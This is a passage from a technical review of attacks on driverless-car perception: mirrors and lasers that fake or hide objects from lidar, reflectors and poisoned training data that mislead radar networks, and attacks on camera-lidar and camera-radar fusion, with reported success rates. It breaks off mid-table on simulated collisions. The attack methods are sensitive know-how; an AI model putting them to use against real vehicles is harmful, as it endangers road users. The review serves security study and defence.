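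A large enough mirror comes closest to producing a convincing fake. The laser beams keep spreading along the whole path from the lidar to the mirror and on to the reflected object, so the image contains about as many points as a real car would at the reported distance. The false cars in earlier attacks had fewer points than that. A detector that reports the mirror image as a car has interpreted its data reasonably. A small mirror is less convincing because it shows only part of the object.

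Even in a large mirror, a phantom shows signs of being a reflection. It appears only within the mirror's outline, as if through a window, and is dimmer because the light reflects off the mirror twice. But a lidar can also detect a real car through an opening, so software has to establish that the panel in front is solid before it can reject the car behind it.

Mirrors can also remove objects from the lidar data. Yahia and colleagues placed one in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from a stationary car, and the cone's points vanished at every angle they tried. An ordinary panel would also have hidden the cone, but would itself have appeared as an obstacle. The mirror reflected the beams to the ground, and Autoware marked the area as free. This too is a measurement error, and the network had little chance of correcting it.

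Reflective sheets on the road can leave the lidar data incomplete and also cause the network to err. *MirrorDrift* (2026) describes Shadow Hack, an earlier attack in which such sheets suppress the returns from the ground. The resulting gap in the point cloud resembles the shadow of a solid object, so the detector reports an object there.

### Objects compared with false signals

| | False laser signals | Shaped or placed objects | Mirrors |
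|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must know | where the lidar is, and its firing pattern to draw a chosen shape | how the detector, or a similar one, responds to test scans | the road layout and roughly where cars carry their lidars |
| How long the effect lasts | while the beam stays on the lidar | while the object stays in place | while a passing car is at a suitable angle and distance |
| What people can see | the equipment, but not the infrared light | the object itself | a reflective panel |

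Zhu and colleagues argued in 2021 that objects are more practical than lasers for attacks because aiming a laser at a moving car is difficult. Later laser attacks on moving cars have weakened this argument. An object still needs no power or aiming, and it can affect every passing car with a susceptible detector. But it remains at the scene as evidence, unless the attacker uses a drone as the object and flies it away.

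Adversarial objects depend more on the specific network than the other attacks do. Carmakers don't usually publish their detectors, and retraining can remove much of the effect, as it did with PIXOR. Changing the network has less effect on mirror attacks because the false position is already in the point cloud. Some objects can also deceive a camera and a lidar together, which a laser aimed only at the lidar does not do.

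Ordinary objects, such as a canoe carried on a car, and mirrors can cause the same errors by accident. Robotics researchers struggled with false points from mirrors and glass long before anyone treated them as an attack.

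## Do networks that read radar fail in the same way?

Small changes to the input can mislead networks that read radar, and a suitable object can hide a car from them. But the one study that attacked learned and hand-written radar methods side by side found the learned ones harder to deceive.

### What the network receives

Lidar detectors usually start from a point cloud. Radar networks start at different stages of the processing:

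- *Raw samples* record the strength of the incoming signal from moment to moment. The network attacked by Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, reads 660 of them at a time.
- *Maps* show signal strength by distance and speed (range-Doppler maps) or by distance and direction (range-angle maps). The gesture-recognition networks in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) read 50 range-Doppler maps at once, each with 80 × 126 values, or about half a million numbers in all.
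- *Sparse point clouds* contain only the echoes that passed the CFAR threshold.

Engineers wrote the filters and thresholds between these stages by hand. This suggests the hypothesis that networks placed earlier in the chain are easier to deceive, because a false signal has to pass fewer filters to reach them.

Networks that read the whole radar map may instead be harder to fool, because a filter discards evidence along with interference. Such a network could detect a false echo that has the right distance but the wrong shape, which software that receives only a list of peaks would miss.

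A direct test would use the same attack on networks that take their input from different stages of radar processing. None of the experiments below did this, so they test the hypothesis only indirectly.

### Noise in the raw echo

Guesmi and Alouani attacked a network at the earliest stage. Their ultra-wideband radar has a range of 6 to 10 metres and, like most lidars, sends pulses lasting a few nanoseconds. Over three months they recorded echoes from cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams on a university campus. A small network trained on 800 of these echoes classified 99.3 percent of the test echoes correctly.

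The researchers then designed noise using full knowledge of the network and tested it mainly on recorded signals. With the noise limited to 0.002 on the paper's scale, one standard method made the network misclassify 87 percent of the echoes. When they shifted the noise by a random delay, its success rate fell to 1 percent, so this attack needed precise timing, as synchronized lidar spoofing does.

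Stronger noise, designed to work on many echoes and at many delays, overcame the problem. Random noise was much less effective, causing errors in 17 percent of cases at a limit of 0.02, compared with more than 54 percent for the designed noise. The network therefore failed mainly because of the noise's pattern, not simply because noise drowned out the echo.

Guesmi and Alouani also tested a hand-written filter that kept only the frequencies carrying 95 percent of the power in real echoes. At a noise limit of 0.05, the filter reduced the success of ordinary universal noise by 34 percent and that of the delay-tolerant noise by 20 percent. But when they designed the noise to stay within the permitted frequencies, it succeeded in 84 percent of cases despite the filter. The hypothesis therefore holds when the attacker ignores the filter, but much less when the attacker knows about it.

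### Gestures altered after the measurement

Ozbulak and colleagues worked one processing stage later, with range-Doppler maps from an FMCW radar. Their data contained 2,347 recordings of nine people making six hand gestures, such as swiping left or giving a thumbs up. The attack had to make the network report a particular wrong gesture, which is harder than causing just any error.

With full knowledge of the network, it succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of cases. The more successful of the two methods typically changed each value by no more than one step on a scale of 255. Success fell when the attacker knew less:

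- An attack made on one network worked on a network of the same design, trained on other people's gestures, in 31 to 79 percent of cases.
- When both the design and the training data differed, it worked in 18 to 30 percent.

Ozbulak and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the time limit they set for each attack. Even so, the uneven transfer resembles the results for lidar detectors.

Some gestures were too short to fill the 50 maps, so the researchers had padded the recordings with neutral maps, in which nobody was gesturing. One variant of the attack changed only this padding. It produced the chosen wrong answer in 84 percent of cases on a small network and 74 percent on a larger one, so the padding affected the networks' answers.

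These results show that radar networks share a weakness of image networks, but not that someone with a transmitter could exploit it, because the radar measured the gestures correctly and the researchers changed the data afterwards. Ozbulak and colleagues note that a small change to a range-Doppler map can make it invalid as radar data. The attack in *Universal Targeted Adversarial Attacks Against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues) was similar and also purely digital, according to *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025).

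Bi and colleagues used a physical object, but they also had to corrupt the network's training. They assumed an attacker could add a few recordings to the training data of a person gesturing while carrying a small metal plate, with the gesture labeled incorrectly. The network then learns to associate the plate with that label. It behaves normally until somebody carries the plate, when it may report a push as a pull. They report a high success rate on a prototype trained with three people and six gestures. The radar measures both the hand and the plate correctly, so the failure comes entirely from what the network has learned.

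### Reflectors that hide a car

The strongest physical evidence comes from Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*. Members of this group had already hidden cars from lidar detectors by placing ordinary objects around them. For radar, they attached two small reflectors to the back of a parked car. Each reflector has many facets at different angles, and the angle of a facet determines how much of the signal returns to the radar:

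echo strength = k × exp(−θ² / (2σ²))

Here θ is the angle between the facet's strongest reflection and the direction back to the radar, and k and σ are constants. When θ is twice σ, the echo has about 14 percent of its maximum strength. Together the facets change the pattern of strong and weak echoes across the car.

The team drove a test car with a 77-gigahertz radar towards the parked car, from 20 metres away to 2 metres. Their detector, RODNet, reads range-angle maps before any CFAR threshold is applied. It found the car in 95 percent of 2,243 radar frames from 40 drives without the reflectors, and in 7 percent of 2,316 frames from 40 drives with them. With the reflectors, it never detected the car beyond 8 metres, but it detected the car in 20 percent of frames within that distance. Attacks that used objects on car roofs to deceive lidar detectors had shown the same dependence on distance.

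How often RODNet missed the car depended on the reflectors' design. With two flat metal boards placed at random, it missed the car in 7 percent of frames, hardly more than the 5 percent it missed with nothing attached. Optimizing the boards' size, position and angle raised this to 30 percent, still far below the 93 percent with faceted reflectors.

The radar was measuring real reflections from a real surface, so this failure is closest to the network misreading a true measurement. Two results suggest that the reflectors often left enough of the car's echo for a network to detect it. Reflectors designed for RODNet hid the car from a different network, RODCSN, in only half of the frames. Retraining RODNet to rely less on a few areas of the car cut the attack's success rate from 92 to 34 percent in simulation.

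Zhu and colleagues also mapped which parts of the car RODNet relied on. These were few and lay close to the parts that reflected most strongly. This resembles the later finding that lidar detectors depend heavily on a car's edges and corners, although the features are different.

The attack also carried over between similar cars. In a road test, the same reflectors hid a second sedan in 88 percent of frames, but in simulation they hid an SUV in only 38 percent. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) warns that the method may not work against radar detectors that don't use a neural network. That is plausible, since a conventional detector responds to strong echoes rather than a learned pattern, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

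Zhu and colleagues did test the reverse case, with a spoofing method that Prateek Nallabolu and Changzhi Li published in 2021. The method was designed to mislead conventional processing, which treats the strongest reflection in an area as the object, so a strong false echo can replace the real car. When they added a simulated version of this signal to their radar data, RODNet still found the car in 85 percent of frames. It relied on the car's whole reflection pattern, which the false echo had not removed.

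This counts against the hypothesis, because a network applied early in the processing chain resisted a signal meant to defeat the later peak detection. But the comparison is incomplete, because the spoofing signal was not designed against RODNet and the paper doesn't report how often conventional processing lost the car in the same frames.

### Learned and hand-written methods compared

Dorje, Madden and colleagues came much closer to making the missing comparison in *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026). They studied the kind of radar that airports use to look for objects under clothing. It scans at close range and combines thousands of echoes into an image. They attacked ten methods of computing that image, five hand-written and five learned.

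The attacker transmits a false signal that the radar receives along with the true echoes. For each method, the researchers searched for the signal that minimizes

‖image under attack − image the attacker wants‖² + λ × attack power

where λ sets how heavily the search penalizes power. They tailored the signal to each method, so the test did not favour methods that the attack had simply not been designed for. The attacker was assumed to know the whole system, including the signal that the radar receives.

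The table gives averages over the five methods in each group. Power is relative to the radar's own signal. Similarity is measured with SSIM, a standard index on which identical images score 1.

| | Hand-written methods | Learned methods |
|---|---|---|
| Power used to conceal the object | 0.23 | 4.6 |
| Power used to replace it with another object | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Concealment with power limited to 0.1: similarity to the clean image | 0.19 | 0.59 |
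| Concealment with power limited to 0.1: similarity to the attacker's image | 0.74 | 0.17 |

Concealing an object from the learned methods took, on average, 20 times as much power as concealing it from the hand-written ones. RMIST, a very resistant learned method, raises that average, but even the least resistant learned method required more than three times the power of the most resistant hand-written one. With the attacker's power limited to a tenth of the radar's own, the hand-written methods mostly produced the blank image the attacker wanted, while the learned methods' images stayed closer to the original. The learned methods had less of an advantage when the attacker tried to replace the object. Under the same limit, one of them, a vision transformer, produced an image closer to the attacker's than to the original.

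The mathematics suggests a reason. Back-projection, one of the hand-written methods, is linear:

image(echo + false signal) = image(echo) + image(false signal)

If an imaging method adds signals predictably, an attacker can erase an object by adding a signal whose image cancels the object's. A neural network combines signals less predictably, and it has learned to produce images like those in its training data. Dorje and colleagues do not establish that this is the cause.

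The methods also did not all process the same data. The researchers built their simulation on signals measured with real radars, but three of the learned methods could handle only simulated data. The other two, RMIST and the transformer, still took 12.5 and 1.9 times the radar's own power. RMIST combines a conventional iterative calculation with learned steps, so its resistance can't be credited to neural networks alone.

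The result also concerns images of still objects about 23 centimetres from the radar, whereas a car radar faces moving objects at much greater distances. Dorje and colleagues did not run a detector on the images. Within these limits, their experiment shows that replacing hand-written radar processing with a network does not necessarily make a radar easier to deceive. Both kinds of processing failed when the attacker had enough power.

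### Copies of a whole measurement

Kortz and colleagues attacked Wi-Fi sensing with a metasurface, a panel of switchable reflectors. For this attack, it doesn't matter which method is weaker, because a perfect copy of a real measurement would deceive any method. The same applies to radar.

In one test, the panel replayed the signal of a person taking 10 breaths per minute. Three published methods for measuring respiration gave rates of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 from the fake signal, although Kortz and colleagues had not tailored it to any of them. The attack required overhearing the system's unencrypted channel reports, which gave the researchers the same data the victim had.

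The activity classifier, a small neural network that recognized 92 percent of genuine recordings, was a harder target and accepted 58 percent of the fakes. When the researchers shuffled each fake in time, it accepted only 19 percent, no better than guessing, so it had been responding to the imitated movement and not to an unrelated quirk of the signal. In a more difficult test, the attacker prepared the fakes in a copy of the victim's room, and 34 percent succeeded. But the classifier recognized only 47 percent of the genuine recordings from that copy, so much of the drop in the success rate came from differences between the recordings rather than from the panel.

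Kortz and colleagues also examined RISiren, an earlier attack that switches a panel between two settings to imitate the Doppler pattern of movement. The Doppler data looked right, but the raw signal contained abrupt rectangular jumps that natural movement does not produce. A network that reads the raw signal could learn to detect these jumps, which software that reads only Doppler data would miss.

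The panel also produced a perfect copy less often as the researchers added antennas or bandwidth, because each setting had to match every antenna and frequency at once. Giving a network data from early in the processing chain can therefore help it, provided it is trained to use the additional evidence.

The experiments differ in what was wrong, and only Dorje and colleagues compared learned with hand-written methods.

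| Experiment | Radar or Wi-Fi measurement | Conclusion | Hand-written method tested for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and Alouani | false, with noise added to the echo | wrong | no |
| Ozbulak and colleagues | correct, but altered afterwards | wrong | no |
| Bi and colleagues | correct | wrong because of corrupted training data | no |
| Zhu and colleagues, reflectors | correct | wrong | no |
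| Zhu and colleagues, simulated spoofing | false | usually correct | no |
| Dorje and colleagues | false | wrong image from both kinds of method | yes |
| Kortz and colleagues | false | often matched the fake | no |

### Why there is less evidence than for lidar

Researchers have far less radar data than lidar data. Ozbulak and colleagues described their 2,347 recordings as one of the larger radar collections of human actions, while the ATLAS lidar benchmark contains more than 460,000 point clouds. Bi and colleagues call the scarcity of wireless data well known. This scarcity also creates a risk, because developers who collect recordings from many contributors may accept corrupted ones.

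Trained networks are scarce too. Dorje and colleagues searched extensively for learned imaging methods and found only one publication that provided both code and trained models.

Makers of commercial car radars generally keep the processing secret, and many units output only a list of detections or tracked objects, which a researcher cannot feed into a network that needs range-angle maps. Zhu and colleagues used the same model of development radar that RODNet was built for, which gives access to data from early in the processing. Their result is therefore good evidence about RODNet but little evidence about the radar in any particular production car.

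The sparse output also limits which lidar experiments researchers can repeat on radar. A nearby car produces enough lidar points to study which parts of its shape a detector uses, but CFAR leaves far fewer radar points. Some attacks target this sparse input, including one in *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers* (2025), but most of the experiments described here used richer data from earlier in the processing chain.

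Physical tests are also difficult. Dorje and colleagues report that low-cost radars do not support the precise synchronization their attack requires, and that scanning a single image can take hours. No published study appears to have compared how a conventional detector and a neural network respond to the same false signals sent to a car radar on the road.

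## Does adding a second kind of sensor help?

Adding a camera to a lidar system stops most false lidar objects if the attacker hasn't accounted for the camera. It protects much less against an attacker who has, and a second sensor helps little if the network hardly uses it.

Driverless cars usually combine several kinds of sensor, but most of the detectors in the experiments above read only one. Researchers most often study the combination of camera and lidar. The camera supplies colour and texture, and the lidar supplies the distance measurements that the camera lacks.

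### Where the data come together

If an attacker makes a lidar detect a car where the camera records only empty road, the system's chance of rejecting the false car depends on the stage at which it combines the two sensors' data.

*Early fusion* combines the data before any network detects objects. In one version, the software calculates which pixel each lidar point falls on and attaches the image information from that pixel to the point. The false points then reach the detector with image information that shows asphalt. No separate step compares the sensors, so the system rejects the false car only if the detector has learned to give a low score to car-shaped points that look like asphalt.

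*Mid-level fusion* converts each sensor's data separately into features, which are numbers describing things like edges and shapes, and then merges the features inside the network. Most current camera-lidar detectors work this way, according to *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023). Here too, the network's training determines how much a contradiction between the sensors lowers the score.

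*Late fusion* runs a complete detector for each sensor and then compares the two lists of objects. In the version that Khan, Islam and Hasan describe, the software projects each lidar box onto the image and looks for a camera box that overlaps it by more than a set amount. The false car has no matching camera box, so a rule can reject it. Developers can read and test such a rule much more easily than a merged network.

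Some systems first find objects in the camera image, and a second network then searches only the lidar points in those directions. The second network therefore never receives the lidar points that form the false car on the empty road.

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone does not reveal which one is wrong, so a late-fusion rule has to favour one kind of error. Suppose an attack deceives the lidar's detector 80 percent of the time and the camera's 10 percent of the time, independently:

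chance that it deceives both = 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent

chance that it deceives at least one = 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 82 percent

If the rule accepts only objects that both detectors report, an attacker adds a false object 8 percent of the time but hides a real one 82 percent of the time. If the rule accepts any object that either detector reports, the two figures swap. Under either fixed rule, the attacker has to deceive both sensors to achieve one of the two goals, but deceiving one sensor is enough for the other.

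### The case for fusion

The best argument for fusion is that different sensors rely on different physics, so an attack on one does not necessarily fool another. A laser aimed at a lidar does not put a car into a camera image, and a sticker that confuses a camera does not change the shape that a lidar measures. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenge the general form of this argument, which is that as long as one sensor is free from attack, some fusion method could use it to detect or prevent the attack.

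Attacking each sensor separately is also difficult because the two false signals must show the same object in the same place within tens of milliseconds, while the car is moving. Car cameras also filter out most infrared light, which makes it hard to attack them with a beam that people cannot see.

The best quantitative evidence that fusion helps comes from Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They repeated the sparse-car attack from 2020 in simulation, adding between 10 and 200 false lidar points to KITTI scenes and leaving the camera images unchanged. Lidar-only detectors reported many of the false cars placed a short distance ahead. Three of the four detectors that also used the camera (Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD) generally reported fewer than 5 percent. The fourth, EPNet,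 was much more vulnerable, but nearly 40 percent of its detections were false even without an attack.

This is a large benefit, and none of the three detectors had a special defence. But few researchers have checked whether the benefit extends to other attacks. In their survey of 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars' perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan found only seven that targeted fusion, and two of those involved satellite positioning. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it against that attack.

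### False points in line with a real car

A single camera shows the direction of an object but does not measure its distance, so the rectangle that a camera detector draws around a car corresponds to a wedge of space that widens with distance. Hallyburton and colleagues put false lidar points inside that wedge, in front of or behind the real car. When the software projects these points onto the image, they land on the car, so the camera and lidar data seem consistent. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but does not need to touch the camera or know the network.

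In one example, a real car 25 metres away produced 238 lidar points. When the researchers added 20 randomly scattered points about 7 metres behind it, Frustum PointNet reported a car at the false position. This detector allows only one object per camera box, so it no longer reported the real car.

The image contains a clue to distance, because a car looks smaller when it is farther away. A car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres looks as wide as one 2.3 metres wide at 32 metres. Most cars are narrower than 2.3 metres, but a truck can be that wide, so checking size would catch large shifts in distance more reliably than small ones.

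Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, four of which used sensor fusion. For nearly every car between 15 and 60 metres away, at least one of the tested combinations of point count and distance made the detector report a false object, although one detector did better beyond 40 metres. An attacker who had to choose one combination in advance would succeed less often. Hiding the real car was harder. At 35 metres, a suitable combination existed for about half the cars on every detector except EPNet.

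Combining several scans did not reliably expose the false points. In one simulated sequence, the researchers made a false car appear to accelerate towards the victim over two seconds, and the tracking software accepted eight of the ten false positions. In another, five false positions within a second made a car ahead seem to pull away.

The physical evidence covers much less. The team used a real VLP-16 lidar and a spoofing device behind a parked car to move false points back and forth along the line of sight, with both the lidar and the device stationary. The team tested Apollo, which combines camera and lidar by late fusion, only on altered data from a driving simulator. In that test, Apollo braked hard for a false object.

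### One object that misleads every sensor

The physical argument for sensor fusion assumes that disturbing one sensor does not affect the other. An oddly shaped object, like those that mislead lidar detectors, breaks this assumption because its shape also changes the camera image.

Cao, Wang and colleagues designed such objects to attack four combinations of lidar and camera detectors from Apollo and Autoware, with full knowledge of the networks. They started from a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car and moved the points on each surface by about 3 centimetres on average. They inserted the objects digitally into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, which is roughly the braking distance from 25 miles per hour.

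The attack succeeded in 91 to 100 percent of scenes. An attack counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no late-fusion rule could have recovered the object. Similarly sized random changes to the cone worked in only 8 percent of scenes, so the particular shape mattered. Toy cars designed for one combination of detectors also worked on the other combinations about 75 percent of the time.

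The researchers tested real objects in two steps:

- On a road, they used only a lidar. Apollo's older lidar detector missed a specially shaped cube, 75 centimetres across, in 107 of 108 scans, and found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99.
- In a laboratory, they used a lidar and a phone camera to record a cone at less than a sixth of its full size. Both detectors missed the special cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one found an ordinary cone at 19 of the same 20.

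In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the special cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone every time. None of these tests used a real car with both sensors. Cao and colleagues tested only late fusion, so their result does not show how a network that merges features would respond.

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to camera, lidar and radar together. The group had already hidden cars from lidar and radar detectors separately. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted in Robophilosophy's *Malicious Attacks Against Autonomous Vehicles*, two small objects kept a vehicle continuously hidden from a real test car. Adding a third sensor does not solve the problem if the same object can mislead all three.

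*Agent-OBJ* (2026) reasonably criticises many earlier attacks on fusion for assuming a level of access to the networks that attackers rarely have. Its own method designs an object using only the detectors' confidence scores, and the resulting objects also misled other detectors.

### Attacks through one sensor

An attacker may need to mislead only one sensor, even when a network merges camera and lidar features, because a disturbance in one set of features can corrupt the merged result.

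Cheng, Choi and colleagues tested this by altering only the camera images. They chose the camera partly because it is the less important sensor in camera-lidar detectors, which work much better with lidar alone than with a camera alone. They used full knowledge of six camera-lidar networks to search for the parts of the image where a printed pattern would do the most damage.

Two of the six networks were sensitive to changes almost anywhere in the image, so a pattern on the road could hide nearby cars and pedestrians. The road pattern lowered the average precision of these two networks from 0.824 to 0.353. The other four were sensitive only where the image showed an object, so the pattern had to be on the object itself. Patterns on the object worked on every network and lowered the detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. This average appears to include a camera-only detector tested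 for comparison. These figures come from altered nuScenes recordings, but the team also tested the patterns in a simulator and in printed form.

Attacking the lidar alone can also fool a fused detector. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) hid a car from one by adding a limited number of lidar points above the car, without changing the camera images.

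Accurate measurements can still cause errors if they arrive late. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes DejaVu, an attack that delays one sensor's data so that the system combines images and lidar scans from different moments. Delaying the lidar by a single scan lowered a detector's average precision by 88.5 percent. The attack requires access to the car's internal network, so an attacker could not carry it out with a roadside transmitter. But it shows that a detector that combines sensors can still depend heavily on one of them.

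### A false object in both sensors

The most direct challenge to fusion would be a false object that appears at the same place in the camera image and the lidar data. Khan and Hasan simulated this in *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026). They pasted pictures of cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI images and added matching clusters of points to the lidar scans, placing the false objects 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported the false object in 342 cases (85.5 percent), with rates of 88 percent for cars and 83 percent for pedestrians.

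The whole experiment was digital. The pictures simulated an infrared projection that would have to pass through the camera's filter, remain detectable in sunlight and stay aligned with the false lidar points as the car moved. The researchers left building the equipment to future work.

More seriously, the experiment does not show what the false picture contributed. The detector was PointPillars, which normally reads only lidar. Khan and Hasan describe a system that attaches image information to the points before PointPillars processes them, but they report no test with the false points alone. Earlier experiments had already made PointPillars report cars using only false lidar points, so the 85.5 percent may reflect the same weakness. To show that agreement between the sensors matters, Khan and Hasan would have to compare matching pairs of false points and pictures with two other cases: false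 points alone, and false pictures in the wrong place.

### Cameras and radar

In October 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five networks that combine a camera with radar (*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*). RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate how far away each part of the image is. All five use mid-level or late fusion, because the researchers could not obtain the code for any early-fusion network.

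They altered nuScenes recordings digitally, one sensor at a time. For the radar, they used three kinds of corruption:

- *distance errors* of 50, 100 or 200 percent;
- *missing points*, with 30, 50 or 70 percent removed;
- *ghost points*, which added 10, 30 or 50 percent to the original number.

The camera attacks were seven kinds of blur and a distortion that imitates an extra lens. The table shows the average precision of the two object detectors under the strongest version of each radar corruption and three of the camera attacks.

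| Change to the data | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| **Radar tests:** no change | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| 200% distance error | 0.365 | 0.530 |
| 70% of points missing | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| 50% extra ghost points | 0.372 | 0.537 |
| **Camera tests:** no change | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.272 | 0.353 |
| Vertical motion blur | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| Lens distortion | 0.270 | 0.366 |

The radar corruptions lowered the scores by 2 to 8 percent, compared with 23 to 26 percent for the camera attacks. Some of the radar effects are too small to interpret. Adding 10 percent ghost points raised RADIANT's score by 0.006 and CRN's by 0.007, and adding 50 percent lowered RADIANT's by 0.008.

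The radar and camera tests start from different scores, even though both start with unaltered data. For CRN the gap is 0.102, almost as large as the drop caused by blur. The paper does not explain this gap, so only the changes within each set of tests can be compared, and only roughly.

Cam&mmWave allows a cleaner comparison because its starting average depth error, 2.037, is the same in both sets. Gaussian blur raised the error to 10.533, about five times its starting value. Adding 50 percent ghost points raised it only to 2.072, and the 200 percent distance error raised it to 2.307. The depth networks were generally more sensitive to wrong radar distances than the object detectors, as one would expect, since they use those distances directly.

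Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to the networks' design. A camera image contains dense information, while the radar in nuScenes provides few points. The object detectors commonly use the image to propose objects and keep only the radar points that fit a proposal. They also give uncertain points less weight. A ghost point on an empty road is therefore likely to be discarded before it affects the result.

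The results do not show that these networks would resist a deliberate radar attack, because the researchers degraded the radar data in general and did not try to create or hide a particular car. An attacker could place all the false points in one lane and move them consistently from one measurement to the next, or put them where the camera already suggests an object. A single false car accepted among thousands of correct detections would barely change average precision, but it could be enough to make a vehicle brake. The researchers also altered only the front camera's images, and blurring every camera on the car might do more damage.

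The small effect of bad radar data is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a system estimates distance as a weighted average:

estimate = w × radar distance + (1 − w) × camera distance

If the radar's weight w is 0.1, a radar error of 20 metres shifts the estimate by only 2 metres. But if the camera is wrong by 20 metres, a correct radar reading reduces the error only to 18 metres. Real networks combine their data in more complicated ways, but the same trade-off applies. A sensor with little influence on the result is hard to exploit, but it also offers little protection when the other sensor fails. With the blurred images, the networks lost much of their accuracy even though the radar data was intact.

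An attack designed for the network may still work through a sensor with little influence, as the printed patterns showed for cameras combined with lidar. Zhou and colleagues did not try a comparable attack through the radar.

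## Does a perception error change what a car or robot does?

A wrong detection can make a car brake for nothing or hit something it should have avoided, but many wrong detections never affect the driving. Three stages usually lie between the detector and the brakes, and each can reduce or increase the effect of an error. A tracker links detections from successive scans into the path of one object, a prediction module estimates where that object will go next, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed.

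If the detector misses a car in one scan, a tracker that has followed the car for several seconds still reports it, so the planner's input hardly changes. If the detector misses the car in many scans in a row, the tracker eventually drops it. Tracking therefore protects against brief removal attacks, but it helps injection attacks, because once the tracker has started following a false car, it can keep reporting that car through a few scans in which the attack fails.

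Prediction tends to enlarge errors, because it extends a wrong speed into the future:

predicted position error = current position error + speed error × time ahead

If a car's detected position drifts sideways by 10 centimetres in each of three scans, a tenth of a second apart, the position ends up only 30 centimetres wrong. But the tracker calculates a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, so a forecast for three seconds ahead is 3.3 metres wrong, almost the width of a lane.

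### The error propagation graph

Zhang, Luo and colleagues, who surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks, drew these dependencies as a system error propagation graph. Its nodes represent attacks on a sensor, errors inside the software, and physical results such as a collision. An arrow from one node to another gives a condition that must hold for the error to pass from the first to the second.

Whether a perception error changes what a car or robot does depends mainly on the error's precision (how closely the attacker controls it), its continuity (whether it persists from scan to scan) and the distance between the false or missing object and the victim. An attack that works in fewer than 90 percent of scans has at most medium continuity, but tracking can raise this to high. Hard braking and collisions happen only when the error is close to the car.

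The survey's worked example is a false car, created by lidar spoofing, that makes a real car brake. The error can take two routes:

- *A false car close ahead* makes the planner brake at once. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors, especially within 5 metres, because a nearby car needs many accurately placed points.
- *A moving false car at medium distance* enters the tracker first. The prediction module extends its motion into the victim's path, and the planner brakes for the predicted collision.

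Zhang, Luo and colleagues regard the second route as achievable with existing techniques, but measurements by Sato and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Sato's group could inject a freely chosen shape into only one lidar, and there the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. At ten scans per second, that shift looks like a speed of 3.5 metres per second, so the tracker would have to smooth out large errors before it could report a steady approach. Both routes also assume that the system gives the lidar more weight than the camera. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localization in the survey were tested against sensor fusion.

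Radar attacks can make a car stop, brake or change lanes when its software relies on radar alone, as Apollo did when Sun and colleagues fed it false radar detections.

The graph shows whether an error can affect the brakes, but not how often it does. Two specialists drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers later reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90 percent rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53 percent approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty.

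Some errors do harm even though the detector still reports the object. In a test on a nuScenes recording, the survey team changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker handles the two classes separately, so it started a new track and discarded the old one. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the car's predicted path disappeared. The Uber test car in 2018 had a similar weakness, since it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time her classification changed. The survey team edited the labels directly and did not show that a lidar attack could switch them at will.

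### A parked car that seems to move

In 2024 Lou and colleagues gave what Zhang, Luo and colleagues call the first physical demonstration of a prediction attack that starts from a perception error. They caused errors in the lidar detections by placing objects around a parked car, so the lidar was measuring real objects throughout. The prediction module then wrongly forecast that the car would move, and the driving system braked hard and unnecessarily to give way to it.

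The attack depends on details of the driving software. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its motion, and may skip the prediction if the object is moving too slowly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that Apollo would make no prediction for the parked car. Earlier attacks had deceived a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. In other situations, the lane largely determines the forecast.

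Making the error last is another obstacle for an attacker. In one of those earlier attacks, another car follows a path chosen to mislead the predictor, and sustaining the error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

### Collisions in simulation

Sato and colleagues tested whether removing a car from the lidar data leads to a crash. They connected Apollo 7.0 to a driving simulator and placed a stationary sedan 200 metres ahead of the simulated car, which drove towards it at 40 kilometres per hour. The attack began once the sedan was within a set distance. They modelled the attack on their measurements of real lidars and ran ten trials for each setting, with small random changes to both cars' positions.

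The table shows the number of collisions in ten trials. Without an attack there were none.

| Lidar and type of removal | Attack starts at 10 m | 15 m | 16 m | 17 m | 18, 19 or 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16, synchronized | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 each |
| VLP-16, unsynchronized | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 each |
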